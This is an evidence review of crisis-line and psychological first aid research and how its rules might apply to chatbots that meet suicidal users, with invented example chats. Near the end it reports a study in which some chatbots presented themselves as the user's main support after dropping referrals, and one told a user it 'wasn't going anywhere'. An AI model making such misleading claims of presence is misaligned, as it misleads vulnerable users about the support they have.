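No controlled trial shows that sending emergency services without consent prevents suicide. Such a trial would be very hard to justify because it would leave some people without an ambulance during an attempt. 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention…* (2024) argues instead that suicidal people are usually ambivalent, that calling a suicide prevention line is a sign of this, and that distress, psychosis or drugs can impair their judgement.

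The point about calling is reasonable, but it applies only when the person at risk made the call. In 2021 data from 163 centres, counsellors sent help without consent in 28% of imminent-risk cases that a third party reported, and with consent in 16%.

988's overall record can't settle the matter either. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower in the line's first two and a half years than earlier trends predicted, but emergency dispatches were only a small part of the service. The favourable interviews by Gould and colleagues don't help because counsellors invited only callers who did not need emergency services.

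The 988 Lifeline acknowledges that an involuntary dispatch can cause trauma and shame, leave someone with a large hospital bill, or reveal to a family that their child is gay. Police are armed and sometimes injure or kill people in a mental health crisis, and Black and Indigenous people, other people of colour, LGBTQ people and disabled people face particular dangers. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* notes that nobody knows how many involuntary dispatches involved police rather than paramedics.

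Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions. When the crisis line dropped the term "active rescue" from its policy in 2022, Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that little had changed in practice. Drapeau, who works for the organisation that runs 988, told CBS that he doubted involuntary interventions could be ended completely, since a caller who has already attempted suicide may need medical care. His example is the strongest case for overriding a refusal, but it doesn't justify doing so for every caller a counsellor judges to be at imminent risk.

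In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. These fears are exaggerated for most callers, but someone who says they intend to act soon has good reason to think either might happen. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid these outcomes. If they do, the counsellor can't help them make a safety plan or limit their access to the means of harm, even though most callers could have had this help without police involvement.

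## Does an empathic, non-judgemental response improve outcomes in a crisis?

PFA, the lay helper courses and crisis lines all call for helpers to listen and show sympathy. One reason is that people who feel judged may hide how bad things are. Another is the belief that warmth itself makes people less distressed and less likely to act on suicidal thoughts. Most of the research on that belief comes from crisis lines.

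### How researchers study crisis calls

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent monitoring | Listen in on calls and rate both the helper and the caller | Raters must guess the caller's feelings, and can't know what happens after the call |
| Before-and-after ratings | Have counsellors ask callers how they feel near the start of the call and again at the end | There is no comparison group, and callers may want to please the person who has just helped them |
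| Follow-up interviews | Phone callers days or weeks later | Many callers refuse or can't be reached |
| Randomised training | Choose at random which centres train their staff first, then compare calls | The result applies to the whole course, not to any one behaviour |

Researchers must randomise counsellor training to show that something the counsellors learned caused callers to do better. This is ethical because every caller still gets an answer, whereas leaving randomly chosen suicidal callers unanswered would not be. Researchers can also test changes in how a crisis line operates. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, in *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, estimated that a new recorded menu led to about 1,400 more answered calls in four weeks.

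Without a comparison group of callers who got no answer, it is hard to tell whether the call caused any improvement. As with PFA, many people would have improved anyway, especially since they tend to call when they feel at their worst. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* covers 33 studies published up to 2018 and rates 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and one of those studied relatives and friends who had called about a suicidal man, not suicidal callers.

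### Distress during and after a call

Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, studied 1,617 callers to eight American centres who were in crisis but not calling about suicide. Counsellors asked them about their mood at the start and end of the call. By the end, callers were less confused, depressed, angry, anxious, helpless and overwhelmed. Researchers reached about half of them again within a few weeks and found that this group's distress had fallen further. The call may have had a lasting benefit, but distress would also have kept falling if people were recovering on their own.

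Outside listeners detect less improvement than callers report. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* describes a study in which researchers listened to 241 calls at ten crisis lines and judged that nearly half of callers were less distressed by the end. The share ranged from 28% at one centre to 64% at another. An earlier study of 617 calls from suicidal people, Mishara and Daigle's *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, found that depressed mood eased in only 14%. Listeners may miss relief that a caller doesn't express, and callers may exaggerate their relief out of gratitude, so the true figure could lie between the listeners' ratings and the callers' own.

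It is fairly well established that distress often falls during a crisis call. It is not known how much of this is due to the counsellor, although differences as large as those in California suggest that it matters who answers.

### Suicidal thoughts and intent

The companion study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007), followed 1,085 suicidal callers to the same eight centres. The research team's own summary, *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005), reports that more than half had a plan, 57.5% had attempted suicide before, and 8% had done something to harm or kill themselves immediately before calling.

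Intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell significantly during the call. Researchers interviewed 380 of the callers an average of two to three weeks later. Hopelessness and pain had continued to fall, but intent to die had not. Since the call, 43.2% of the 380 had thought about suicide again, 7.4% had made plans and 2.9%, or about 11 people, had made an attempt. Intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of later suicidality, so a counsellor has good reason to ask about it again before hanging up, even if the caller sounds calmer.

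Outcomes for all suicidal callers were probably worse than these results suggest. Counsellors assessed only about half of the eligible people who called the centres. Of those they didn't assess, about a quarter were at high risk of suicide and another quarter refused or hung up. The callers who later gave an interview were also at lower risk than those who didn't. The study therefore provides the least evidence about people in the most danger and people who disliked the call.

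Silent monitors have seen less change than callers report. In a Canadian study of 1,206 calls, suicidal urgency fell in 16%, rose in about 8% and stayed the same in 76%. The scale was coarse, running from suicidal thoughts without a plan to a decision to act within 24 hours, so a caller could feel much less alone and still get the same rating. Even so, *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which cites the Canadian figures, describes the effects of helplines as generally small.

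How researchers ask about a call also makes a big difference to the answers. When the 2007 team asked suicidal callers an open question about how the call had helped, 14% said it had stopped them from harming or killing themselves according to Kalafat and colleagues, or 11.6% according to Joiner (2007). Gould and colleagues (2025) asked directly how far the call had stopped people from killing themselves, and 88.1% said a little or a lot. The callers and the services differed, but probably not enough to explain a gap this wide. A caller who wouldn't think to say that the call saved their life may still agree that it helped when an interviewer suggests it.

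Later reviews mostly agree that suicidal distress falls after a crisis line call. *Intervention among Suicidal Men* summarises a review of 18 studies in which crisis lines appeared to reduce immediate suicide risk, though the reviewers warned of "sub-optimal designs". *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. In studies without a comparison group, natural recovery could explain the fall.

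### Which helper behaviours go with better calls?

Mishara and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of what counsellors do. Their monitors listened to 2,611 calls to 14 American centres in 2003 and 2004. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) compares what counsellors did with published models of good practice and describes great variation between centres. A companion paper relates counsellors' behaviour to what happened in the 1,431 calls from people in crisis.

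Better outcomes were associated with empathy, respect, a supportive approach with good contact, and collaborative problem-solving, in which helper and caller talk through the problem and work out what to do. They were not associated with active listening, which in this research means mainly reflecting back what callers say and feel so that they can find their own way forward.

It seems odd that empathy matters when active listening doesn't. This may be because empathy was a judgement about how the helper came across, while active listening was a set of techniques. A helper can repeat a caller's words back without seeming to care. It's also possible that most helpers listened reasonably well, so differences in listening couldn't explain why some calls went better than others.

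The second explanation would fit what callers say. When asked how the call had helped, 39% of suicidal callers in the 2007 study mentioned being listened to or allowed to talk, the most common answer. About 16% mentioned warmth and 13% mentioned options for dealing with their problems. So listening is probably necessary, but a helper who only listens may leave out something useful.

Mishara's results can't show that empathy caused the improvement. The monitors rated both the helper and the caller, and a monitor who liked the helper may have been more likely to hear relief in the caller's voice. Some callers are also easier to help, and a helper is likely to sound more empathic with someone who is open and grateful than with someone who is drunk and shouting.

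In the 2025 study, Gould and colleagues had callers themselves rate the counsellor on three scales. One covered connection, including whether the counsellor empathised and took time to listen. The other two covered problem-solving and safety, including discussion of suicidal thoughts and reasons for living. Callers who gave higher ratings on any scale were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call.

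Each extra point on the connection scale was associated with 24% lower odds of renewed suicidal thoughts, compared with 13% lower odds on each of the other scales. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the connection scale had only four levels in the analysis and the others had eight. If the effect of each step is constant, the odds are about 56% lower at the top of the connection scale than at the bottom, and about 62% lower for each of the others. The study therefore doesn't show that warmth matters more or less than practical help.

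The researchers argue that gratitude can't easily explain the link with later suicidal thoughts. But callers rated their counsellors about two weeks after the call, when they already knew whether the thoughts had returned, and those who had a bad two weeks may have remembered the counsellor less favourably. The researchers also didn't adjust for how suicidal callers were at the start, because reducing suicidality is what counsellors are trying to do. Yet thoughts came back for 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on them, compared with 27.9% of those who had not been at all likely to. If the most suicidal callers also found it hardest to connect with a counsellor, that alone could produce some of the association.

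The average connection score was also high, at 13.85 out of 15, so the study in effect compares very warm calls with slightly less warm ones.

A helper's experience may also affect outcomes. In the Canadian study, suicidal urgency rose in 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with at least 140 hours of experience and in 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced helpers. Practice may have made helpers better, or the worst helpers may have left before they reached 140 hours.

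### The ASIST trial

The strongest evidence that a counsellor's approach affects callers comes from *Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013). The trial tested the two-day ASIST course at 17 centres of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988). The researchers randomised when each centre got the training and compared centres that already had it with those still waiting.

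Monitors listened to 1,507 calls from suicidal people in 2008 and 2009. LivingWorks (2016), the company that sells ASIST, states that the monitors didn't know which training a counsellor had received. This is an important strength, because expecting trained counsellors to do better might have biased the monitors' assessments.

| By the end of the call, the caller seemed | Odds ratio with ASIST | 95% confidence interval |
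|---|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 | 1.39 to 2.18 |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 | 1.18 to 1.82 |
| More hopeful | 1.35 | 1.04 to 1.77 |
| Less depressed | 1.31 | 1.01 to 1.71 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the improvement was more common with trained counsellors. For example, if half of callers became less suicidal with an untrained counsellor, a ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% did with a trained one. The results for hope and depression are less certain because both intervals come close to 1.

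Warmth doesn't seem to explain the benefit of ASIST training. According to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), counsellors with the training were no more likely than others to show empathy, validate the caller, build rapport or let the caller talk about their feelings. They also didn't assess suicide risk more thoroughly. But they kept callers on the line longer and talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who could help. Callers did better when counsellors did some of these things.

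That last finding is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomised the training, not the individual behaviours. Reasons to live are much easier to discuss with a caller who can already think of one. Still, the trial fits with Mishara's finding that active listening was not linked to better calls. Together they suggest that suicidal callers benefit when counsellors act on what they hear.

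Counsellors in the comparison group also had crisis line training, which overlaps with ASIST, and presumably most of them were kind to callers. The main difference was that the other group had learned some extra skills. The trial can't show what would have happened with cold helpers, so it isn't evidence that empathy is unimportant. It also followed callers only until the end of the call, so it provides no evidence about suicidal thoughts the next day or later attempts.

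### Text and chat services

Crisis services that work in writing are the closest human equivalent to a chatbot, but there is less research on them. The 33 studies in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* include only three with results from online chat and none from text messaging.

Gould and colleagues summarise two American surveys published since then. Among suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service, two-thirds said it had helped and nearly half said they were less suicidal by the end. Nearly 90% of people who texted Crisis Text Line, a separate service, found the conversation helpful, though many of them weren't suicidal. Of those who were, nearly half felt less suicidal afterwards. In both surveys, people did better when they felt the counsellor was engaged with them.

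These figures are lower than those for phone calls, where 97.7% of suicidal callers said they had been helped. But chat and text users answered an automatic survey, while callers spoke to an interviewer about two weeks later. It is easier to say that a conversation was useless on a web form than to an interviewer, so the comparison can't show that chat and text work less well than phone calls.

Texters with high scores for depression, anxiety or social isolation were less likely than other texters to feel helped, and more likely to finish the conversation feeling more depressed, overwhelmed or suicidal.

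Researchers who read the logs of 526 chats with a Dutch suicide prevention service in 2013 judged that 20.2% of users felt better by the end, while 33.1% did not seem to. Ambivalence about suicide improved in 18 chats, worsened in 15 and didn't change in 156. The other 337 chats had no rating, so the ambivalence results support hardly any conclusion. The missing ratings do illustrate how little a reader can tell about someone's state from text alone.

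### When the helper is cold or dismissive

In 15.6% of the crisis calls that Mishara's monitors heard, the helper fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, helpers told callers to go ahead and kill themselves. In two others, the research team had to start an emergency rescue because the caller was at imminent risk and the helper had not started one.

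Callers were less likely to hang up on helpers who were empathic and respectful. This is the most direct evidence that a poor response drives people away, though some who hung up may have been angry before anyone answered. Callers who hang up also lose whatever practical support the helper could have offered, so empathy may be useful even if it doesn't reduce suicidal thoughts by itself.

The evidence on whether people seek help again later is indirect. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, asked callers with a referral what had kept them from using it. About a third of those who hadn't used any mental health service gave reasons such as distrust of professionals, a bad past experience or the stigma of getting help. More than half thought the problem wasn't serious enough or that they could handle it without treatment.

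A bad experience could mean a dismissive doctor, a drug with unpleasant side effects or a therapist who moved away. Some suicidal people also refuse help because of the state they are in, however well others have treated them. None of these studies followed people after a dismissive response to see whether they were slower to ask for help again than similar people who had not been dismissed. A delay is plausible, and a helper loses nothing by being polite, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

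### Deaths

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* rates only one study at low risk of bias. That study followed older users of a telephone helpline in Hong Kong, whose suicide rate was 2.6 times that of older people in general. This does not show that the helpline caused harm, because people who were already lonely, ill or suicidal were more likely to use it. The same problem affects any comparison of callers with everyone else.

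Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole populations. A 1997 meta-analysis of 14 studies compared suicide rates in places with and without suicide prevention centres, or before and after a centre opened, and found a preventive effect overall. But places that open such centres may differ in other ways, and suicide rates change for many reasons.

The launch of 988 in July 2022 provided a larger test, but researchers reached conflicting conclusions in two studies published in 2026. In a research letter, Patel, Liu and Jena estimated that suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower than earlier trends predicted. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 suicides in this age group between the launch and the end of 2024, compared with a predicted 39,901. The researchers found no similar fall in England, which had no comparable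 launch. Among Americans aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, deaths were only 4.5% below the prediction.

The letter also compares states by how much answered calls rose. In the ten states with the largest increase, 146%, suicides in the younger group were 18.2% below the prediction. In the ten with the smallest, 24%, they were 10.6% below. AJMC describes this as a possible dose-response relationship, in which more calls go with fewer deaths. But calls rose only about a sixth as much in the second group of states, while the gap between predicted and actual suicides was more than half as large. Something other than the extra calls was probably responsible for much of that gap.

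Even the gap between the two groups may not be due to 988. The policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with more 988 use may also have been investing more in other kinds of suicide prevention.

In *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026) compared states that had failed to answer many of the calls routed to them before 988 with other states, because the former had the most to gain from the new funding. These states then answered more calls, but their suicide rates did not fall detectably relative to the other states. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even a modest short-term reduction.

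This is the better design for finding out what extra local capacity does, but it can't detect a benefit that reached every state equally, such as a number that is easier to remember. Some calls that a state missed before 988 went to national backup centres, so the improvement for callers may have been smaller than the one in the state's own record.

KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that American suicides peaked in 2022, fell until 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while contacts to 988 kept growing. These national figures don't settle the disagreement, so it is still uncertain whether crisis lines reduce deaths. Neither study of 988 compared warm counsellors with cold ones, so even a clear fall in deaths would not have shown that empathy was the reason.

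### Keeping in touch afterwards

The best evidence on deaths is about continued contact after the crisis. Trials of the WHO programme, which involved nine contacts over up to 18 months, found about 80% lower odds of suicide. Guidance for crisis centres from 988 Lifeline (2022) cites research by Motto and Bostrom in which patients who received follow-up contact had a significantly lower suicide rate over the first two years. *Developing a Hypothetical Model for Suicide Progression in Older Adults* describes a service that regularly phoned older people at risk and sent help in an emergency. The suicide rate fell among the women.

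Crisis lines have tried something similar. SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017) describes a study of suicidal callers to six centres who agreed to follow-up calls from a counsellor. Of those interviewed, 79.6% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, and people who received more calls were more likely to say so. Despite the article's title, the study shows only that callers believed this. People who found the calls useful were probably also more willing to keep answering them, which could explain the link with the number of calls.

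Follow-up contact is kind because it shows people that someone remembers them, but it may also work by reminding them of appointments or catching a new crisis early. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)*, the protocol for a Dutch trial, plans five phone calls over a year, partly to keep people in treatment. A single sympathetic conversation by phone or chat, with no follow-up, can't do any of these things.

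## Which of these rules can a chatbot follow, and which must change?

In one of the practice cases in WHO's PFA guide, a car has hit a man in a village, and he is lying in the road with his wife and daughter beside him. The helper asks a villager to phone for an ambulance, gets others to redirect the traffic and stops someone from moving the injured man. Then the helper calms the wife, notices that the daughter isn't speaking, and helps arrange for an aunt to look after her that night.

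If the wife had turned to a chatbot, it could have written most of what the helper said, but it could not have seen the traffic, noticed the girl's silence or asked the ambulance crew where they were going. Rules about wording therefore carry over fairly well. Rules that depend on sight, timing or local knowledge must be redesigned, and a few can be followed only with another person's help.

| Rule in human practice | Fit | What a chatbot can do |
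|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge feelings | Nearly intact | Name what sounds painful, in a sentence |
| Don't judge | Nearly intact | Avoid blame, and avoid telling people how to feel |
| Don't press for the story | Nearly intact | Let the person choose what to tell |
| Ask directly about suicide | Nearly intact | Use plain words, one question at a time |
| Keep messages short | Nearly intact | Write a few sentences, then stop |
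| Promise nothing false | Nearly intact | Admit what it doesn't know |
| Look for danger | Needs redesign | Ask about injuries, surroundings and company |
| Allow silence | Needs redesign | Tell the person there is no hurry |
| Stay with the person | Needs redesign | Keep the conversation open after a referral |
| End help properly | Needs redesign | Leave something useful in every message |
| Know the local services | Needs redesign | Ask which country, then use a checked list |
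| Check that someone is safe | Needs another person | Ask who can be with them |
| Remain physically present | Needs another person | Help bring someone to them |
| Make a warm handover | Needs another person | Prepare the person for the call |

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists using guidance written for human helpers among companies' unsolved problems. Because the evidence behind these rules comes from people helping people, we have to decide which ones a chatbot can follow and which must change mostly by considering what each rule is for.

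### Rules that carry over

A chatbot may have the least to learn about being non-judgemental. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis. A third said they had turned to it because they feared people would judge them, and 26% because they didn't want to burden anyone.

A helper should ask directly about suicide but shouldn't press someone to describe what happened. Both rules follow from what the helper needs to know. A helper can support someone through the night without the details of an assault, but needs to know whether that person is thinking of suicide because the answer changes what should happen next.

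Keeping messages short takes some effort, because language models tend to write a lot. *Enhancing Mental Health Support through Human-AI Collaboration* (Almakinah, Norcini-Pala and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from GPT-4 and Mistral Large with counsellors' answers to ten popular questions from an advice website. The counsellors wrote less and asked more questions. Those models are long out of date, but clinicians who wrote a protocol in *Risk and Refusal* (2026) still told a model to stay under about 150 words. Even that is long for someone in a panic. In WHO's sample conversations, the helper never says more than about 50 words at a time.

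The ban on false promises also covers reassurance. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed an expert who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and she pointed out that seeking reassurance is a common compulsion. A chatbot that calms the same fear twenty times a night may be making it worse. She suggested telling the person that it is all right not to know.

### Rules that need redesign

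A chatbot cannot look at the person, so it has to ask whether they are hurt, where they are and who is with them, and rely on answers it cannot check.

Silence is harder for a chatbot to use. *Remote Psychological First Aid* (2020) lists it as a listening technique even for remote helpers, and it can work on the phone because the caller can tell that someone is on the line. In a text chat, it looks like a fault. The nearest equivalent is a short message that asks for nothing, such as "Take your time. You don't have to write anything yet."

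Staying with the person means, at a minimum, keeping the conversation open when it becomes serious. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk.

Human helpers can plan how to end a conversation. *Remote Psychological First Aid during COVID-19* (2020), a Red Cross and Red Crescent guide, has separate advice on ending a call. Chatbot users usually end the conversation themselves, often without saying so, and any message may be the last. The chatbot therefore shouldn't delay useful help. If someone has said they are suicidal, one of the first few replies should include a way to reach help.

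A PFA helper looks up local services in advance, but a chatbot can't do this if it doesn't know which country the user is in. It can ask, or give the crisis line number for the most likely country and offer to look up others. It needs a list that somebody keeps up to date, because a plausible but wrong number could be the only one a suicidal person tries.

### Where another person has to help

When a user stops replying, they may have fallen asleep or hurt themselves. A chatbot can't tell which, and it can't go and check on them itself. Asking "are you safe?" is still worthwhile, but the chatbot can't confirm that a yes is true.

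The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks companies to provide a warm handover to services such as Crisis Text Line or 988 whenever their AI detects acute distress. Participants in the workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz's primer accompanied called this a core design problem that remains largely unsolved. A company could build the connection, but the handover would also require a counsellor who is free to accept it and a user who agrees to it.

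A chatbot that can't connect someone directly to a crisis line can still do more than give the person a number. It can explain what happens on a crisis call, help the person decide what to say first and keep the chat open while they dial. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, suggest letting people practise the call beforehand.

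### An order for the replies

Together, these rules suggest a sequence:

1. **Acknowledge** what the person has said, briefly.
2. **Ask one direct question** about the most serious danger their message suggests.
3. **Respond to the answer** before moving on, even if it isn't the expected one.
4. **Help with the next hour**, including making the surroundings safer.
5. **Connect** the person to someone they can name, or to a specific service.
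6. **Return** to how they are now.

The third and sixth steps are the easiest to neglect. The ASIST trial somewhat supports the third, and the crisis-line findings on callers' intent to die at the end of a call are a reason to include the sixth.

The order of the steps has to change in an emergency, because someone who has already hurt themselves needs an ambulance first. The steps all come from human practice, which makes them a reasonable starting point but doesn't show that they work when software follows them.

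### Panic after an accident

Priya, an invented user, writes at eleven at night that she was in a car crash two hours ago. Her heart is pounding and she can't stop shaking.

The chatbot replies, "That sounds frightening. A lot of people shake after something like that. Are you in any pain, or did you hit your head?" (*Acknowledge feelings; look for danger by asking.*) Nothing Priya has written suggests suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot asks directly about injury, which software can't tell apart from panic. She says a paramedic checked her at the roadside and found nothing wrong. She is home now, but everything looks unreal to her.

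"Try putting both feet flat on the floor and pressing down. Then tell me three things you can see. There's no hurry." (*Help the person feel calm; allow silence.*) After a few minutes she lists the kettle, the cat and a calendar, then writes that she should have braked sooner.

"It makes sense that your mind keeps going back to it. You don't have to go through it with me tonight unless you want to." (*Don't judge; don't press for the story.*) The chatbot doesn't tell her that the crash wasn't her fault, because that might not be true.

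"What would make the next hour easier?" (*Ask what the person needs.*) She doesn't want to be alone, but her husband works nights. She could ask Joan next door, except that she can't think what to say. The chatbot offers a text message: "I was in a crash tonight. I'm not hurt but I'm shaken up. Could you sit with me for a bit?" (*Connect to a named person.*)

When Priya writes that Joan is on her way, the chatbot answers, "I'm glad she's coming. How is the shaking now? If you get chest pain or a bad headache later, or feel confused, call an ambulance." (*Return to how they are; know the limits of first aid.*)

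### Suicidal thoughts at one in the morning

Sam, also invented, is 26. He writes that he has ruined everything and his friends would be better off without him.

"I'm sorry. That sounds very painful. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" (*Acknowledge feelings; ask directly.*) He says yes, most nights, and tonight is worse.

"Thank you for telling me. Have you done anything to hurt yourself tonight, or do you think you might?" (*Respond to the answer, then ask about behaviour and intent.*) He hasn't hurt himself, and he doesn't know whether he will. He has thought of a method, and what he would need is in the next room.

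"Then let's focus on tonight. Could you go somewhere away from it while we talk? If you're in the US, you can call or text 988 now and keep writing here. If you're somewhere else, could you tell me where, so I can look for a line there?" (*Make the surroundings safer; find a local service; stay.*) The chatbot can suggest that Sam move away from the thing without knowing what it is.

Sam moves to the kitchen but won't contact 988. "What puts you off?" (*Ask about barriers.*) He is afraid they would send the police.

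"They send emergency services on a small share of calls, mostly when someone is in immediate danger. I can't promise it wouldn't happen. Is there anyone you'd rather have with you?" (*Promise nothing false; respect the person's decisions.*) His flatmate Leo is asleep down the hall, but Sam doesn't want to be a burden.

"I can see you feel like a burden tonight. If Leo were the one sitting in the kitchen, would you want him to wake you?" (*Validate the feeling without agreeing with the conclusion.*) Saltz and Leibowicz describe skilled clinicians doing both of these things. Sam admits that he would, and the chatbot helps him decide what to say: "I'm having thoughts of suicide. Can you sit with me, and take something out of the flat?" (*Connect to a named person.*)

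Ten minutes later, Sam writes that Leo is with him and has taken it away. The chatbot replies, "I'm glad you woke him. Are the thoughts stronger, weaker or about the same as when you first wrote?" (*Return to how they are.*) Sam says they are a bit weaker.

"Could Leo stay with you tonight and help you call a doctor in the morning? I can't check on you, so it matters that someone can. You can still use 988 later, even though you didn't want to tonight." (*End help properly; state limits.*) The last sentence of this reply follows a WHO rule that helpers should make it clear people can still have help later if they refuse it now.

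If Sam had said he was about to act, the chatbot should have told him at once to wake Leo and call emergency services. Sam is also unusually cooperative. A real user might ignore half the questions or have no one nearby to wake.

### Should a chatbot recite the C-SSRS?

The chatbot covered many of the screener's topics with Sam without going through the screener itself. It asked about thoughts of suicide, intent and what he had done that night, and he mentioned a method himself. It didn't ask about past attempts or whether he had a worked-out plan.

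Those gaps are the best argument for reciting the questions. Fixed wording stops a model from softening "killing yourself" into something vaguer, and a fixed order stops it from skipping a question. Fixed questions are also easier to audit than improvised ones, because a company can check whether its chatbot asked all six.

But the six-question screener is meant to be part of a system in which someone acts on the answers, such as a nurse in a clinic. A chatbot that asks all six questions and then gives a phone number has put the person through an assessment with no one there to act on the answers. Someone who writes every night could also be asked all six questions every night.

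The clinicians' protocol in *Risk and Refusal* sorts the person's post by risk in a separate step and bars the model from mentioning the risk level or the screening. If a post suggests a crisis, the model's reply plainly expresses concern and offers 988. Hiding the screening makes the reply sound more natural, but it is in some tension with WHO's rule that helpers be honest. If a user asks whether the system is assessing them, the chatbot should say yes.

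For a general chatbot, adapting the C-SSRS is better than reciting the full screener. The chatbot should still ask about suicide as bluntly as the original does and, if the answer is yes, ask about intent and recent behaviour. Reciting the full screener makes more sense in a service whose staff will read the answers and act on them.

### A gatekeeper, or something more?

Saltz and Leibowicz's primer raises the gatekeeper comparison only as a question, but Kaveladze and colleagues propose gatekeepers as a model for chatbots. They want chatbots to ask about risk, stay engaged during a referral, work out next steps with the user and admit their limits. Several of them worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two worked for LivingWorks, which sells gatekeeper training. They argue for this approach but do not test it.

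The comparison is attractive partly because a gatekeeper doesn't claim to treat anyone and directs the person towards other people. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 60% of respondents took a constructive step after talking to the AI: 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. But the respondents had chosen to use AI and mostly liked it, and only four of the 53 had turned to it with active suicidal thoughts.

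None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the AI kept recommending one. One became frustrated by the repeated referrals and went to sleep. This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper that can only offer a phone number.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help at first, and did so in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. They differed in how long they continued after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first.

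| Share of replies after a refusal that | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urged outside help | 99.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% | 2.6% |
| Asked about the user's safety | 2.0% | 97.0% | 79.9% | 100% |
| Asked what stood in the way of getting help | 2.1% | 1.6% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Acknowledged the chatbot's limits | 90.2% | 40.4% | 26.2% | 1.3% |

The third row is the most revealing. A good gatekeeper would ask Sam what puts him off seeking help, but only 2.0% of 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked this kind of question. The chatbots that gave up urging outside help soonest also tended to present themselves more often as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80), which is the opposite of what gatekeepers learn to do. However, Claude Opus 5.5 brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations after the subject had changed.

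These results come from models without the extra instructions and safeguards that companies may add to their apps, and the scripted user never explained a refusal. They also don't show that more persistence is better, and Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. WHO tells helpers not to be pushy, while gatekeepers learn to persuade. Asking about the obstacle satisfies both rules because it takes the refusal seriously without dropping the subject.

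A chatbot probably has to be somewhat more than a gatekeeper. If a user refuses every referral at three in the morning, it has nobody to pass them to, so it needs PFA's calming techniques and parts of a safety plan to help them through the night. Kaveladze and colleagues accept this. They say the conversation should stay available to adults and older teenagers who see it as their best option, but they want stricter safeguards for younger children.

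The gatekeeper is a good model for the goal of the conversation, but a chatbot may have to keep talking for longer than a gatekeeper would. One of Ajmani's interviewees offered a question that serves that goal and also suits a longer conversation: "do you have a place or person you can go to tomorrow for support?"

### Can a machine say it cares?

WHO tells helpers, "Don't exaggerate your skills." For a volunteer, that mainly means not posing as a counsellor. A chatbot can break the rule without claiming any qualification. In one of Nepal's conversations, Claude Opus 5 responded to the first refusal by telling the user that it was there and wasn't going anywhere. This is true in the sense that it will answer the next message. But people who hear this from a friend would expect the friend to notice if they stopped replying.

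Whether a chatbot should say "I care about you" is a harder question. The protocol in *Risk and Refusal* has the model tell people that it cares about their safety. Crisis volunteers say similar things to strangers, and warmth may keep people talking. But a volunteer could actually have that feeling, while nobody knows whether a language model has anything comparable, so neither the model nor the company can vouch for the claim. WHO also asks helpers to be genuine and sincere, so the claim can't be justified as a kind lie.

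The simplest solution is to talk about the person. "Your safety matters" and "I'm taking this seriously" are warm and don't depend on what the chatbot feels. If Sam asks whether the chatbot really cares, it should say that it is an AI, that it isn't certain whether it has feelings, and that it can help him think about tonight but can't come over.

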